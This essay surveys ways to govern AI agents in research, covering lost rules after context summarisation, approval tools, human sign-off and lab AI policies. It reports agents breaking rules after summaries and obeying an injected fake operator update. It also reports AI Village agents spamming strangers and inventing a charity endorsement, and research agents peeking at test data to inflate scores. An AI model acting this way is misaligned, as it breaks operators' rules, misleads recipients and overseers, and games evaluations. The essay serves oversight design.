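*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulations with seven models. No model broke a rule while it was in full view, but after one summary the models broke 30% of them. Violations barely rose for rules that models tend to follow anyway because of their training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. For an organisation's own rules, such as a spending limit, violations rose from zero to 50%. Most of a research group's protocol consists of rules like these. Chen used very short summaries, however. In a separate test, violations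 fell from 28% to 7% as the summary limit rose from 15 words to 300, so a group whose harness writes longer summaries can expect a smaller effect.

Salle and colleagues used longer and more realistic tasks. The first summary lost about one of the three rules against cheating, and the tenth had lost about two, although the summary instructions explicitly told the model to keep constraints. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and never all three, while GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of users' requests for features but 36.8% of their instructions about what not to do or touch. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the prohibitions. An agent can also work out what it was building from its files,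 but a prohibition may appear only in the conversation.

The remedy is to keep standing rules out of the text that the harness summarises. In Chen's tests, a rule in a preserved system message kept its full effect, while the same rule given as a user's instruction was violated in half the runs. Restoring the rules verbatim after every summary also eliminated violations and took about 47 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wang and colleagues used a separate program to extract the rules and attach them to each summary, which preserved over 90% of them, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary summaries.

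Other text can still override a preserved rule. When Chen added a fake operator update to the conversation cancelling the preserved rules, the agents broke them in 17% of runs. Labelling the rules as impossible to override reduced this to 10%. Chen concludes that a complete fix needs a channel for the operator's authority that is separate from the text the model reads.

### Reasoning about rules, or proving facts

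Two proposals from 2026 disagree about whether an agent's own reasoning can count as a control. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent which reasons about its rules before each consequential action will comply more reliably than one with a filter around it. They say that people in well-run organisations mostly follow rules because they think before acting, and seldom because somebody stops them. They also cite a finding from the psychology of compliance that rules people have made their own hold up better than rules that depend on surveillance. They assume that a language model can do the same kind of thinking, because it can read a rule in plain language and work out whether it applies.

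In one system, a program collects the rules that apply and adds them to the prompt before every call to the model. The rules are in four layers: those for all agents, for one workflow, for one agent and for a temporary situation. If rules from different layers conflict, the more general one applies. The agent states what it intends to do, reviews the rules, and then proceeds, corrects itself or passes the decision to a person, recording its reasons each time.

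Bandara and colleagues tested this on a supermarket supply chain, running each of four scenarios ten times. The agents decided correctly in 38 of the 40 runs, and the reasoning added an average of 0.65 seconds per action. They were right to refer 19 cases to a person, but should have referred 20. In the case they missed, the agent misjudged a $45,000 order although the limit was $10,000. The other error involved a supplier who wasn't in the company's register. In both cases the agent had the right rules and recognised the problem, but then reasoned to the wrong answer.

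Both errors broke rules that a few lines of ordinary software could have enforced every time, one by comparing two numbers and the other by looking up a name. This is the best objection to the proposal, and it remains unanswered because the study didn't include an external filter for comparison. The analogy with people is also weaker than it looks, because Bandara and colleagues concede that a model reads the rules afresh each time rather than absorbing them over years. Their system is therefore a careful form of instruction. Supplying the rules again before every call should protect them from bad summaries, but Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection could still defeat the rules, and they recommend adding fixed enforcement wherever a rule must never fail.

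Salfeld-Nebgen starts instead from the way society controls doctors, which is to require a valid licence and a patient record before a pharmacy will dispense certain drugs, rather than to monitor doctors' thoughts. Salfeld-Nebgen also assumes that whether an action is right often depends on facts outside the agent, such as whether software passed its tests. An agent can be wrong about such facts or invent them, so somebody else should vouch for them. Salfeld-Nebgen therefore gives the agent no power to carry out actions that an organisation has designated high-risk. The agent has to bring evidence to a gatekeeper program, which has that power.

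The agent first declares the action, and the gatekeeper returns a unique number and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects a cryptographically signed statement from each outside system on the list. Each statement carries the number and an expiry time as well as the signature, so the agent can't forge it, reuse it for another action or save it for later. The gatekeeper checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. To release software, for instance, the agent must show that the tests passed and covered at least 80% of the code, that two people approved the change, and that no serious security flaws remain. The gatekeeper refuses the action if any required evidence is missing.

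Salfeld-Nebgen built a working prototype and illustrated it with the software release and a medical prescription, but reported no measurements. The main weakness is that the evidence covers the action but not its purpose, so an agent can pursue a harmful goal through steps that each have the required evidence, as Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges. Many research decisions also depend on facts that no outside system holds. For example, a university can confirm that an ethics board approved a survey, but no database can confirm that a question is worth a stranger's time.

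The choice between the two should therefore depend on the type of rule. If a program can determine whether an action breaks the rule, the agent's opinion only adds a chance of error. If the rule requires judgment, the agent's reasoning is useful, but only as advice to whoever makes the decision.

### Authority that has to be renewed

Permissions can also become outdated. A group may let an agent write to enrolled householders every Monday, then change its mind about what the agent may ask them, and nobody may be watching when the next run begins. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) addresses this with standing delegation, a long-lived grant of authority that the agent cannot use directly. The grant specifies the agent, the most it may ever do, its schedule and an end date. At the start of each run, the system uses the grant to issue a short-lived permission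 for that run only, under the latest version of the owner's rules. A rule changed on Sunday therefore applies to Monday's run, and if the owner revokes the grant, the system issues no further permissions.

This arrangement is part of AgentBound, a larger framework that also checks the owner's rules and the receiving website's description of what an action does, then applies the strictest verdict. Kaul and colleagues have designed a benchmark for it but left the results for a later release. Even without results, renewal is a sensible idea, particularly compared with approvals that last as long as the sandbox does. But it updates only the rules that the system enforces. An agent that keeps its own notes, as the Village's agents do, may still have an outdated rule in them and keep attempting actions that the system now refuses.

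### One rule written three ways

The nitrate group wants its agent not to contact people outside the project. As a prompt line, the rule could read:

> Do not contact anyone who is not on the project's contact list. This covers email, replies, web forms, comments and posts, even when a page asks you to get in touch. Outsiders have not agreed to give us their time. If you need something from one of them, save a draft in the outbox folder and carry on with other work.

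The wording is specific, gives a reason and offers an alternative, as Bandara and colleagues recommend. It also covers routes that the group hasn't thought of. But nothing stops the agent from writing to the hydrologist anyway, and the group may not find out until the hydrologist replies. The group also needs to keep the line where the harness never summarises it. Chen tested a similar rule, against emailing anyone outside the company, and agents broke it in 62% of runs after one summary.

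Enforcing the rule through permissions means giving the agent a mail account that delivers only to listed addresses, no login on any site where it could post, and an allowlist that permits only reading. The email to the hydrologist then fails even if the model tries to send it. Some harmless requests also fail, because certain databases accept searches only as submitted forms. And the account will still deliver to a listed address that is a mailing list with 400 strangers on it.

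The group can also write the rule as a check, a program that compares every recipient, including anyone copied in, with the contact list before a message is sent. It blocks the email to the hydrologist and sends the agent an instruction to save a draft. Unlike the permission alone, it can treat a reply differently from a first message if the group wants that. But it works only if the program can detect that a message is about to be sent. Willison notes that the Village's agents send mail through the ordinary Gmail page, clicking its buttons as a person would. A check on tool calls would receive only a click at some point on the screen, with no recipient to look up.

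The group can fix this by giving the agent a dedicated email tool, putting the check on that tool and blocking webmail sites, so that messages have to go through the check. The prompt line then covers any remaining routes. The agent could still tell an enrolled householder that unsafe water is safe, because the householder is on the list. To catch that, somebody who knows about nitrate has to read the message before it is sent.

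## Human sign-off before an agent acts

Sign-off needs a named person who can examine an action and decide whether it goes ahead, but an approval step can also allow actions automatically under a rule. When the nitrate group's check allows a message because the recipient is on the contact list, nobody has signed off on it. A researcher does sign off when they read the agent's draft reply to a householder who asked whether the well water is safe for a baby, and decide to send it.

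### What people approve

Someone who says "I approved it" may have approved the agent's plan, allowed a type of action in advance, approved one action, or read the log afterwards.

Approving a plan takes little effort because there is nothing to undo yet. Hutchison (2026), in *Reading List*, gives the example of CircleCI, which makes tools for testing and releasing software. The company found that people were discovering too many design decisions only when they reviewed the finished code, so an engineer now approves an agent's design before the agent writes any code. But a plan doesn't include the final text of the agent's messages, so the nitrate group could approve a plan to ask three hydrologists for unpublished readings and never learn that the agent had offered one of them co-authorship.

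According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, users can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. Approving a type of action suits appointment reminders, which are all much alike. But it sets a standing rule for messages that don't exist yet, so the person hasn't signed off on any of them. A system can also apply an approval more broadly than the person meant. Anthropic found that the classifier in its auto mode sometimes treated a user's approval of one action as permission for a later, similar one.

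The strictest definition of approving a single action comes from Apache Magpie's *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026), a set of rules for agents that help people run open-source projects. Each confirmation authorises one specific change. A standing approval doesn't count, and neither does a countdown that treats silence as approval. An agent may propose several changes together, but the maintainer must be able to accept or refuse each one. An agent may eventually merge minor work, such as formatting, on its own. The project must first confirm changes by hand for at least two release cycles and check that its contributors are better off for it.

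Reading a log can't undo an email the agent has already sent, but it can prevent the next bad one. Apache Magpie requires a log entry for every change, with the time, the maintainer's identity, the proposal and what the agent then did. People can also use such a log to check the reviewers, because someone who has approved 400 requests in a row may have an excellent agent or may have stopped reading the requests.

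### Conditions for a real decision

The reviewer has to see the text that will go out, because a summary such as "Reply to the householder's question about infants" doesn't show that the message calls unsafe water safe. Apache Magpie therefore has the agent display the finished text exactly as readers will see it. For email, the agent may only save a draft, and its drafting tool has no send function. The maintainer opens the draft in an ordinary mail program and presses Send.

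According to Hutchison, Google's servers that connect agents to Google Workspace require the user's explicit confirmation before they send an email or change who can see a file. The Apache Software Foundation's *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files*, a draft that the foundation has not yet adopted, relies instead on telling the agent not to publish, and says this prevents it from doing so. That is optimistic, since agents can lose such instructions when the harness summarises a conversation. A check built into the mail tool or the service still works if the summary leaves the instruction out, provided the agent has no other way to send mail.

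The reviewer also has to understand the content. Hutchison describes an agent at Anthropic that was rewriting a service in the programming language Rust and had to match the old version's behaviour. It did this partly by copying a tool's description into a file. The new version matched the old one, but an engineer rejected the change because the software was supposed to fetch such descriptions from the service that supplied them. A reviewer who knew only that the outputs matched would have approved it. In the nitrate project, the person who knows how nitrate affects babies should review the advice about them, even if somebody else is free sooner.

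The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. These duties begin in December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to the annotated text of the EU AI Act's *Article 14*. An agent that collects water readings would probably not be high-risk, but these requirements are reasonable for any reviewer. They are weakest on automation bias, because a reviewer who is aware of the bias can still be affected by it.

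Apache Magpie's argument for individual confirmation uses the example of a tool that sorts 200 proposed code changes in ten minutes, or one every three seconds, which is too fast for anyone to review them. Yet the same rules let a maintainer type "all" to approve everything at once after the agent has listed every item, and nothing ensures that the maintainer has read the list.

A reviewer must be free to refuse an agent's request, which depends more on the research group than on the software. If a student has to explain each refusal to a professor who wants the data by Friday, the student will rarely refuse. It helps if the agent can carry on with other work, so that a refusal doesn't hold up the project.

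The last condition is that the log must name the person who approved the message. If it records only that "the lab" approved it, nobody in particular has to explain it. The Apache Software Foundation's draft requires a named person to approve whatever an agent produces for the public, but acknowledges that its rules "cannot make that approval considered". It warns that a project that merges an agent's work unread follows the wording of the rule but not its substance. A log can prove who clicked and when, but not that the person understood the message or felt able to refuse it.

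### The Village's outreach approval tool

The AI Village's agents must use a tool called "request outreach approval" before they contact strangers or post on websites meant for humans. The agent submits the message's recipient and content, and the organisers approve or deny the request. After a denial, the system prompts the agent not to go ahead.

Binksmith gives the criterion for approval as "substantial value to the human recipient". This is demanding, because a message can be accurate, polite and harmless and still fail, as most thank-you notes from a stranger's AI agent would. Benefit to the agent doesn't count, which is sensible in an experiment where the agents' goals are often arbitrary.

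Ordinary research correspondence would often fail the same test. The nitrate group's request for unpublished readings helps the group a good deal and does very little for the hydrologist, who has to find the file. Scientists send each other such requests anyway because they expect to need the same favour themselves. A research group that copied the Village's criterion would have to refuse most requests for data, so it needs a different one, perhaps whether a colleague in the field would think the request reasonable and worth the time to answer.

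The organisers judge the value of a message themselves because they have seen agents overestimate the value of their outreach or fail to consider it at all. One reason is that agents can misread the response. In October 2025 the agents built a tool for checking whether people qualify for poverty benefits and emailed more than 50 charities and other non-governmental organisations about it. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) reports no replies, but according to Kozobarich, one charity, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automatic.

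The agents treated the rejection as proof that their tool was useful and saved it to memory for use in future messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people. An agent with that in its memory would have good reason to rate its next email highly. Asking it to estimate the email's value more carefully wouldn't help, because it would be relying on false evidence.

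The organisers can misjudge value too. In a reply that Willison quotes, Binksmith wrote that people reacted more negatively to the Christmas thank-you emails than the organisers would have predicted. A person who approves a message may therefore be wrong about how a stranger will take it. Unlike the agents, though, the organisers understood the complaints and changed the rule.

The tool also has a technical weakness, because it relies on agents to follow instructions. Their own email accounts still work, so an agent that forgot the rule could presumably send a message without asking, or send one after being denied permission. Google's confirmation step, or a mail account that only the organisers can send from, would be harder to bypass.

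Outsiders can't tell how often the organisers refuse an agent's request to send a message, because neither the AI Village FAQ nor AI Digest's description of the Village dataset gives the number of requests, approvals or refusals. Researchers can apply for access to the dataset, which covers about 1.14 million steps of computer use, and could probably work out the figures from it. A count of the messages that agents sent to strangers without asking for approval would be even more useful.

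### How people approve in practice

Most of the evidence on approval comes from coding agents, because their users face many requests. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August 2026 it reported 97%.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because nearly all the requests may be fine. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical 10,000 actions by Codex agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted a person under the manual setting, but a second model reviewed them instead and refused seven. If those refusals were right and the model missed nothing, a person who approved all 720 without reading would have been correct 99% of the time. People quickly learn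 that reading makes no difference, and then they miss the seven requests they should have refused.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. The testers were paid professionals who knew they were in a coding study, but not that it concerned approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that auto mode allowed.

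The testers had less reason to be careful than most users. They worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, and people probably look harder when an agent is about to delete their own data. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were just as low at the start of the session. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which Gomes and McPeak wrote for the coding tool Cursor, also describes people who stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

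Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, using data from users who had agreed to share it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because a model graded the harm and users chose their own settings, so people who keep manual approval may be doing riskier work.

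Many users eventually stop reviewing individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had completed about 750 sessions. Others write approval rules so broad that they have much the same effect. By June 2026, 43% of active users of the command-line version had a rule that allowed any command run through an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's staff had similar rules.

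Anthropic doesn't think this means people are giving up on oversight. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that they were watching and stepping in when something went wrong. Supervising this way is sensible for an agent that edits code, but it works badly for email, because the interruption comes too late.

The same Claude Code users who accepted 97% of permission prompts rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Plans appear less often than permission prompts and are written for a person to read and disagree with, whereas a prompt may show a line of code with effects that are hard to work out. An email draft is closer to a plan, so people may review drafts better than they review commands, at least while there are few drafts.

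The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If only those actions needed approval, 10,000 actions would produce 80 requests, compared with the 720 in OpenAI's example. The comparison is rough because the two companies' figures cover different uses and a model classified the actions in Anthropic's sample. Still, a group that requires sign-off only for external or irreversible actions will probably ask its reviewers for far fewer decisions than one that requires it whenever the agent leaves a sandbox.

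### Reviewing 300 messages

Even a sign-off rule that covers only messages to strangers can overwhelm a reviewer. The Village's agents once sent about 300 emails in two weeks, most of them with errors. Suppose a research group's agent drafts 300 messages, 180 of which contain an error. A reviewer spends three minutes on each message and discards 90% of the faulty ones and none of the good ones.

The review takes 15 hours. The reviewer catches 162 bad messages and misses 18, which go out with the 120 good ones, so about 13% of what strangers receive is still wrong. If the reviewer returns the 162 for correction, rereading them adds about eight hours.

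A 90% catch rate is also optimistic. If the reviewer did no better than Anthropic's testers, about 156 bad messages would go out after the same 15 hours. Emails are easier to read than commands, so the true figure is probably in between. The group could estimate the reviewer's catch rate by adding a few deliberately bad drafts to the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches.

The table compares other arrangements under the original assumptions.

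| Arrangement | Review time | Bad messages sent | Good messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | None | 180 | 120 |
| Read all 300 | 15 hours | 18 | 120 |
| Read a random 60 and send the rest unread | 3 hours | About 148 | 120 |
| Read a random 10 and stop everything if one is bad | 30 minutes | Almost always none | Almost always none |
| Approve one shared template, then check names and addresses | Under 3 hours | None, or 180 if the reviewer misses the error | 300, or 120 if the reviewer misses the error |
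| Cap the agent at 30 messages and read them all | 1.5 hours | About 2 | 12 |

Sampling is a good test of a whole batch but a poor filter, because the reviewer can't catch errors in unread messages. If 180 of 300 messages are bad, the chance that a reviewer finds nothing wrong in a sample of ten is less than one in 2,000, so half an hour is enough to learn that the agent isn't ready. Sampling is much less useful when errors are rare. If only six of the 300 messages were bad, a sample of ten would contain none of them about five times in six.

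Batching means approving messages together, which saves the most time when they share a template. The row in the table assumes that all 180 errors are the same false sentence, like the invented endorsement from Heifer, and that the reviewer spends 20 minutes on the template and 30 seconds on each recipient's details. If the reviewer still has a 90% chance of catching the sentence, an average of 18 bad messages are sent, the same as when the reviewer reads all 300. But there is now a 10% chance that all 180 are sent and a 90% chance that none are. The reviewer should therefore use some of the time saved to check the template more carefully, for instance by asking the charity whether it uses the tool.

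A cap on messages reduces both the harm and the reviewer's work. With 30 messages, the reviewer could spend ten minutes on each and finish in five hours, a third of the time needed to review all 300 at three minutes each. The cap has to apply to what the agent submits, because a reviewer who still receives 300 messages saves no time by being allowed to approve only 30. Some useful messages will never go out. That loss is small if the agent can tell which of its messages matter most, but the Village's experience with agents' estimates of value suggests that a person should choose the recipients.

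### Whether agents should contact strangers at all

Willison's main objection to the Village's emails was that agents, which will obviously make mistakes, were allowed to send unsolicited email to real people without any human review. Willison also makes a stronger claim, that the decision to take up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision". On that view, sending even an accurate and useful message is wrong if no person decided to send it.

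Binksmith answered that agents can't do the real tasks that the Village studies without dealing with the outside world. This argument has some merit, because a simulated venue manager responds only in the ways its designers thought of, while a real one may ask about insurance or ignore the email. Binksmith also thought that the Christmas emails had wasted very little time, though he accepted that the organisers should have changed the prompt sooner.

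The problem with the organisers' case is that they gain the knowledge while the burden falls on strangers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The burden on each recipient is small, but that doesn't amount to consent. Some people will agree if asked. Schiavo, in *PRIMARY HOPE*, describes seeing a tweet and offering to help with an event that the Village's agents were organising, partly out of curiosity about how the models would behave. The organisers could recruit more people like this and let the agents write to them freely. Volunteers would be friendlier than the public, so the agents would look more successful than they are, but nobody would receive mail they hadn't agreed to.

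The approval tool also shows the organisers every message an agent submits, including the ones they refuse, so they can still study whom the agents try to contact and what they try to say. The organisers lose only strangers' reactions to the refused messages, which are the ones least worth a stranger's time.

Willison's stronger claim also has a difficulty. A human decision doesn't make a message welcome, since people decide to send enormous amounts of spam. And somebody who learns from an agent that their software has a serious security flaw may not care whether a person thought of telling them. Willison could reply that the agent can alert its operator, who can then decide to pass the warning on. That would usually do little harm, except when the operator is asleep and the flaw is urgent.

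The Village's tool meets the demand for human review, but how the reviewer uses it determines whether a human makes the decision. A reviewer who asks "would I take up this person's time for this?" is making the decision, even though an agent suggested the action, while one clearing a queue of 300 is mostly just not objecting to what the agent has already decided.

Most research groups can't use the organisers' defence, because they aren't studying how agents treat strangers. The nitrate group, for example, only wants the readings. One of its researchers can decide to ask the hydrologist, have the agent draft the email, correct the draft and send it under their own name. This takes a few minutes and gives the hydrologist a person to reply to.

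## Scientific judgment that stays with researchers

A research group can require sign-off on every email its agent sends and still let the agent decide what a study concludes. Scientific judgment consists of choosing the question and the method, deciding what the evidence shows, and deciding when a result is ready for others to rely on. Labs with written AI policies mostly want people to keep making these decisions, but they disagree about how much of the other work a person has to do to decide well.

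### Judgment, labour and checking

Research labour means carrying out steps towards an aim somebody has already set. In the nitrate project, an agent can enter the kit readings, compare them with laboratory values and draw the plots. Checking means comparing finished work with a standard, such as confirming that the numbers in a table match the data. Agents increasingly do this too. *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare* (Moore, 2026) reports that Anthropic's research platform, Claude Science, includes a reviewer agent that checks citations, calculations and figures.

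But researchers must decide how far a kit reading may differ from the laboratory value before the kit counts as inaccurate. Checking can't settle this, because it depends on what people will use the reading for. A kit that is accurate enough for mapping nitrate across a county may be too inaccurate for a parent mixing infant formula, so the researchers have to choose which use they are testing.

The Transmitter's *How to collaborate with AI* recommends writing a fixed program that scores any proposed solution, then letting an AI search for solutions that score well. One neuroscience lab used this approach to study how cells in the mouse brain respond to visual patterns. According to the article, an AI that can verify its solutions runs no risk of making up wrong answers. That's true only if the score captures what the scientists want to know. A formula could fit the recordings very well but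 explain nothing about the brain, and a researcher would have to recognize the problem.

Scientists already use AI to help choose research questions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the model what to investigate when exploring a research direction, but when developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. All three authors work for OpenAI, and their data don't include any checking the scientists did outside the chat.

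A scientist who picks one of ten questions proposed by a model is still making a choice, at least if they know the field well enough to reject all ten. Scientists may soon face many more such choices. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. The scientists also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for verifying AI output.

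### What the policies require

*How, when and why to use agentic AI in our neuroscience labs* (Schuck, 2026) argues that labs should set a policy deliberately, because whatever people quietly start doing will soon be the norm in a lab that puts off the decision. Schuck, a neuroscientist at the University of Hamburg, watched a demonstration of Claude Code in March 2026. At the lab's retreat three weeks later, several people used agents to prototype a complex analysis of their own data within a day, which shocked the rest of the lab. Students asked whether anyone would still have patience for slow training, and how much of an agent's output they needed to understand. Many researchers are improvising. Aiken (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools but only 27% thought they had adequate training.

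The policy that came out of those discussions, Schuck's *Lab Policy on the Use of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), consists mostly of guidelines. In most cases, lab members develop questions, interpret results and write arguments themselves, and may hand over reformatting and simple code to AI. The policy draws on Gureckis's *Lab AI Policy* (2026), which sets out rules for a lab at New York University under the principle "prefer code over trust".

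In *My lab's AI policies and norms* (2026), the developmental psychologist Michael Frank sets stricter rules about text for his lab at Stanford. *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, from a computer science lab at Columbia University, requires people to write every first draft themselves, even of a Slack message. Another computer science lab, at the University at Buffalo, opts out of AI for writing, brainstorming and developing methods, according to its *genai policy* (2026).

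| Policy | Writing | Code and analysis | Before publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | People write every word of a paper | Agents may write code, with version control and tests | An AI reviews the paper; the authors state how they used AI, or that they didn't |
| Gureckis | AI may help, but every factual claim needs a primary source | Researchers test AI-assisted statistics on simulated data and publish the tests | Every reference must exist, and a person must have read at least its abstract |
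| Schuck | People write first; AI may then criticise or polish | People learn basic programming and read important code line by line | The same checks on references; authors disclose substantive AI use |
| Columbia University | People write the first draft | Agents may write code, but the researcher must be able to discuss it unaided | No separate rule |
| University at Buffalo | No AI drafting | AI may help with debugging and plots | People verify sources by hand and document AI use |
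| Kempner Institute | AI may produce a draft for a person to check | People read the code behind a reported result | People verify the results of fully autonomous runs; authors disclose substantial AI use |

Frank's disclosure rule is the strictest of these. If authors mention AI only when they have used it, readers of a paper with no statement can't tell whether no AI was used or the authors forgot to mention it. Requiring a statement either way removes that ambiguity, though readers still have to trust that the statement is true.

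Frank is strictest about prose and Gureckis about code. Gureckis's rules do more to protect the result, because a bug in the analysis can reverse a finding no matter how carefully a person wrote the paragraph reporting it. The rule on references is weaker because an abstract often leaves out the detail an author is citing, so reading only the abstract will miss many wrong citations.

The Kempner Institute's handbook comes closest to a rule about when researchers can rely on a result. It tells them to treat the results of an end-to-end autonomous run as leads to verify rather than findings to report, and to link every reported number to the record that supports it. It also says that the more capable and autonomous an agent is, the more careful the review must be. Under its advice to match autonomy to the stakes, the nitrate group's agent could label plots unattended but could not conclude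 that the kit is safe to use for infant formula.

### What 17 scientists told Ai2

Ai2, an institute that develops AI models and scientific tools, interviewed 17 scientists about where they would welcome agents, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would need. It published the findings in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. The interviewees worked in the natural, applied and social sciences, and Ai2 recruited them through a researcher network from its earlier survey work. All were in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026).

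Ai2 sorted the interviewees' concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Validation means being able to check the work, as several interviewees did by comparing AI answers with the original publications. Privacy covers confidential data, especially data about study participants. Objectivity includes the worry that a tool will retrieve only studies that support a favoured hypothesis. Accountability requires somebody to verify the findings and take responsibility for them, and transparency lets researchers see how the agent reached an answer.

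Many interviewees wanted to delegate large-scale data processing, coding, documentation of procedures and administrative work to AI. They agreed less about tasks that require more judgment. One biologist would not use AI to generate research ideas, but an anthropologist thought it could write the routine parts of a paper's methods and results. Some welcomed AI comments on their own manuscripts but worried about confidentiality and fairness if reviewers used AI on other people's unpublished work. A political scientist complained that content restrictions on models could obstruct research on political violence.

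A sample of 17 can reveal concerns but can't show precisely how common they are. If one scientist in ten held some view, a random sample of 17 would include at least one such person about 83% of the time. But if five of the 17 held a view, the share among all scientists could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 56%. This sample also wasn't random, and people who join a research network and agree to an interview about agents probably have stronger opinions than most. Ai2 called the study exploratory. The interviewees discussed agents they had only imagined as well as tools they had used, so some of the limits they set may change with experience.

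*From Overload to Insights* (2026) found that scientists were willing to rely on an agent that cited its sources, explained what it was doing and let them intervene. This supports Ai2's finding about transparency, but it doesn't show that the agent deserved their trust, since a citation may reassure a scientist who never opens it.

### A proof that nobody has followed

Suppose an agent writes a 100,000-line proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean accepts the proof, but no mathematician can explain why the theorem is true. The theorem is still proved, and having people read all 100,000 lines would add little confidence, because people are much worse than Lean at checking steps.

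Somebody still has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the theorem intended in the paper. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula that looks right can express a different claim. This comparison takes mathematical judgment, but it may involve only a page or two. Mathematicians also decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

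The lab policies would differ on this proof. It fits Gureckis's preference for code over trust almost perfectly. But the Columbia rules require a lab member to be able to answer a reasonable first follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. "Why does the theorem need that assumption?" is a reasonable question, and nobody could answer it. The sensible course is to let others rely on the theorem and to say openly that nobody yet understands the proof. People can know that the theorem is true without understanding the proof, though they will need to understand it to use its ideas elsewhere.

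### Code that its author cannot explain

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. An analysis can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes automated research systems that looked at test data during training and picked easier benchmarks over representative ones. Test data are meant to measure how a model handles cases it hasn't seen, so looking at them early inflates the score. Someone who reads only the write-up will see an impressive score, which is why the Kempner Institute wants researchers to read the code.

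The Columbia rule about follow-up questions doesn't require complete knowledge. The head of the lab admits to not knowing when Python clears unused memory while running a model. But other details matter a great deal. For example, an agent might limit a model's reasoning to 500 tokens when the experiment needs thousands, and a student who doesn't know about the limit can't interpret the results. Or the agent might report that it found and fixed a bug, and if the student can't say what the bug was, the head of the lab can't work out which earlier results it affected.

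Gureckis relies more on testing. Before anyone in the lab applies AI-assisted statistical code to real data, they must run it on simulated data with known properties. Suppose the nitrate group's agent writes a script to estimate average nitrate in 100 wells. Sixty wells average 8 milligrams per litre, and the other 40 average 0.5, which is too low for the kit to detect. The true average is 5, but if the script treats undetectable readings as missing, it reports 8. A simulation would expose this error, but only if it included wells with undetectable nitrate levels.

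A test catches only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to simulate. Reading the code might reveal a line that drops low measurements, but only to someone who can read code and knows why those measurements matter. A group that has time should do both for any result it plans to publish.

Schuck's policy lets researchers build quick prototypes they only partly understand, as long as they tell collaborators what they don't understand and follow up with solid work. This is reasonable because nobody is relying on a prototype yet. By the same standard, a result is only a promising lead if its author can't explain the code behind it, and the author shouldn't submit it as a finding.

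Asking another agent to redo the analysis is only a limited check. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks* had agents reproduce results from 16 published papers. The success rate ranged from 30% to 87% depending on the paper, so a failure may mean that the agent was wrong, not the paper. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) found that people with AI help were no better than people without it at judging whether quantitative social science is reproducible, although newer models may have changed this.

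### An AI reviewer that finds more than the author

Frank reads the lab's papers before submission, often several times, and then has an AI review them. Frank now considers it irresponsible to submit a paper without such a review, and writes, "I am embarrassed by how much the agents catch that I have missed!" Lab members must consider the AI's suggestions but can reject them, since some will be wrong.

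The best support for this rule comes from *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), which tested several AI models and two commercial review tools on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. All the systems together caught 93, so a lab gains a lot by using more than one. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An author is better placed to catch omissions because the author knows what happened in the study, while a reviewer sees only what the paper mentions.

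Litvak didn't measure false alarms. A system that flags every sentence would catch many errors and be useless, so a lab can't estimate from the catch rates alone how much time a review will save. It's also unclear how closely planted errors resemble those in real papers.

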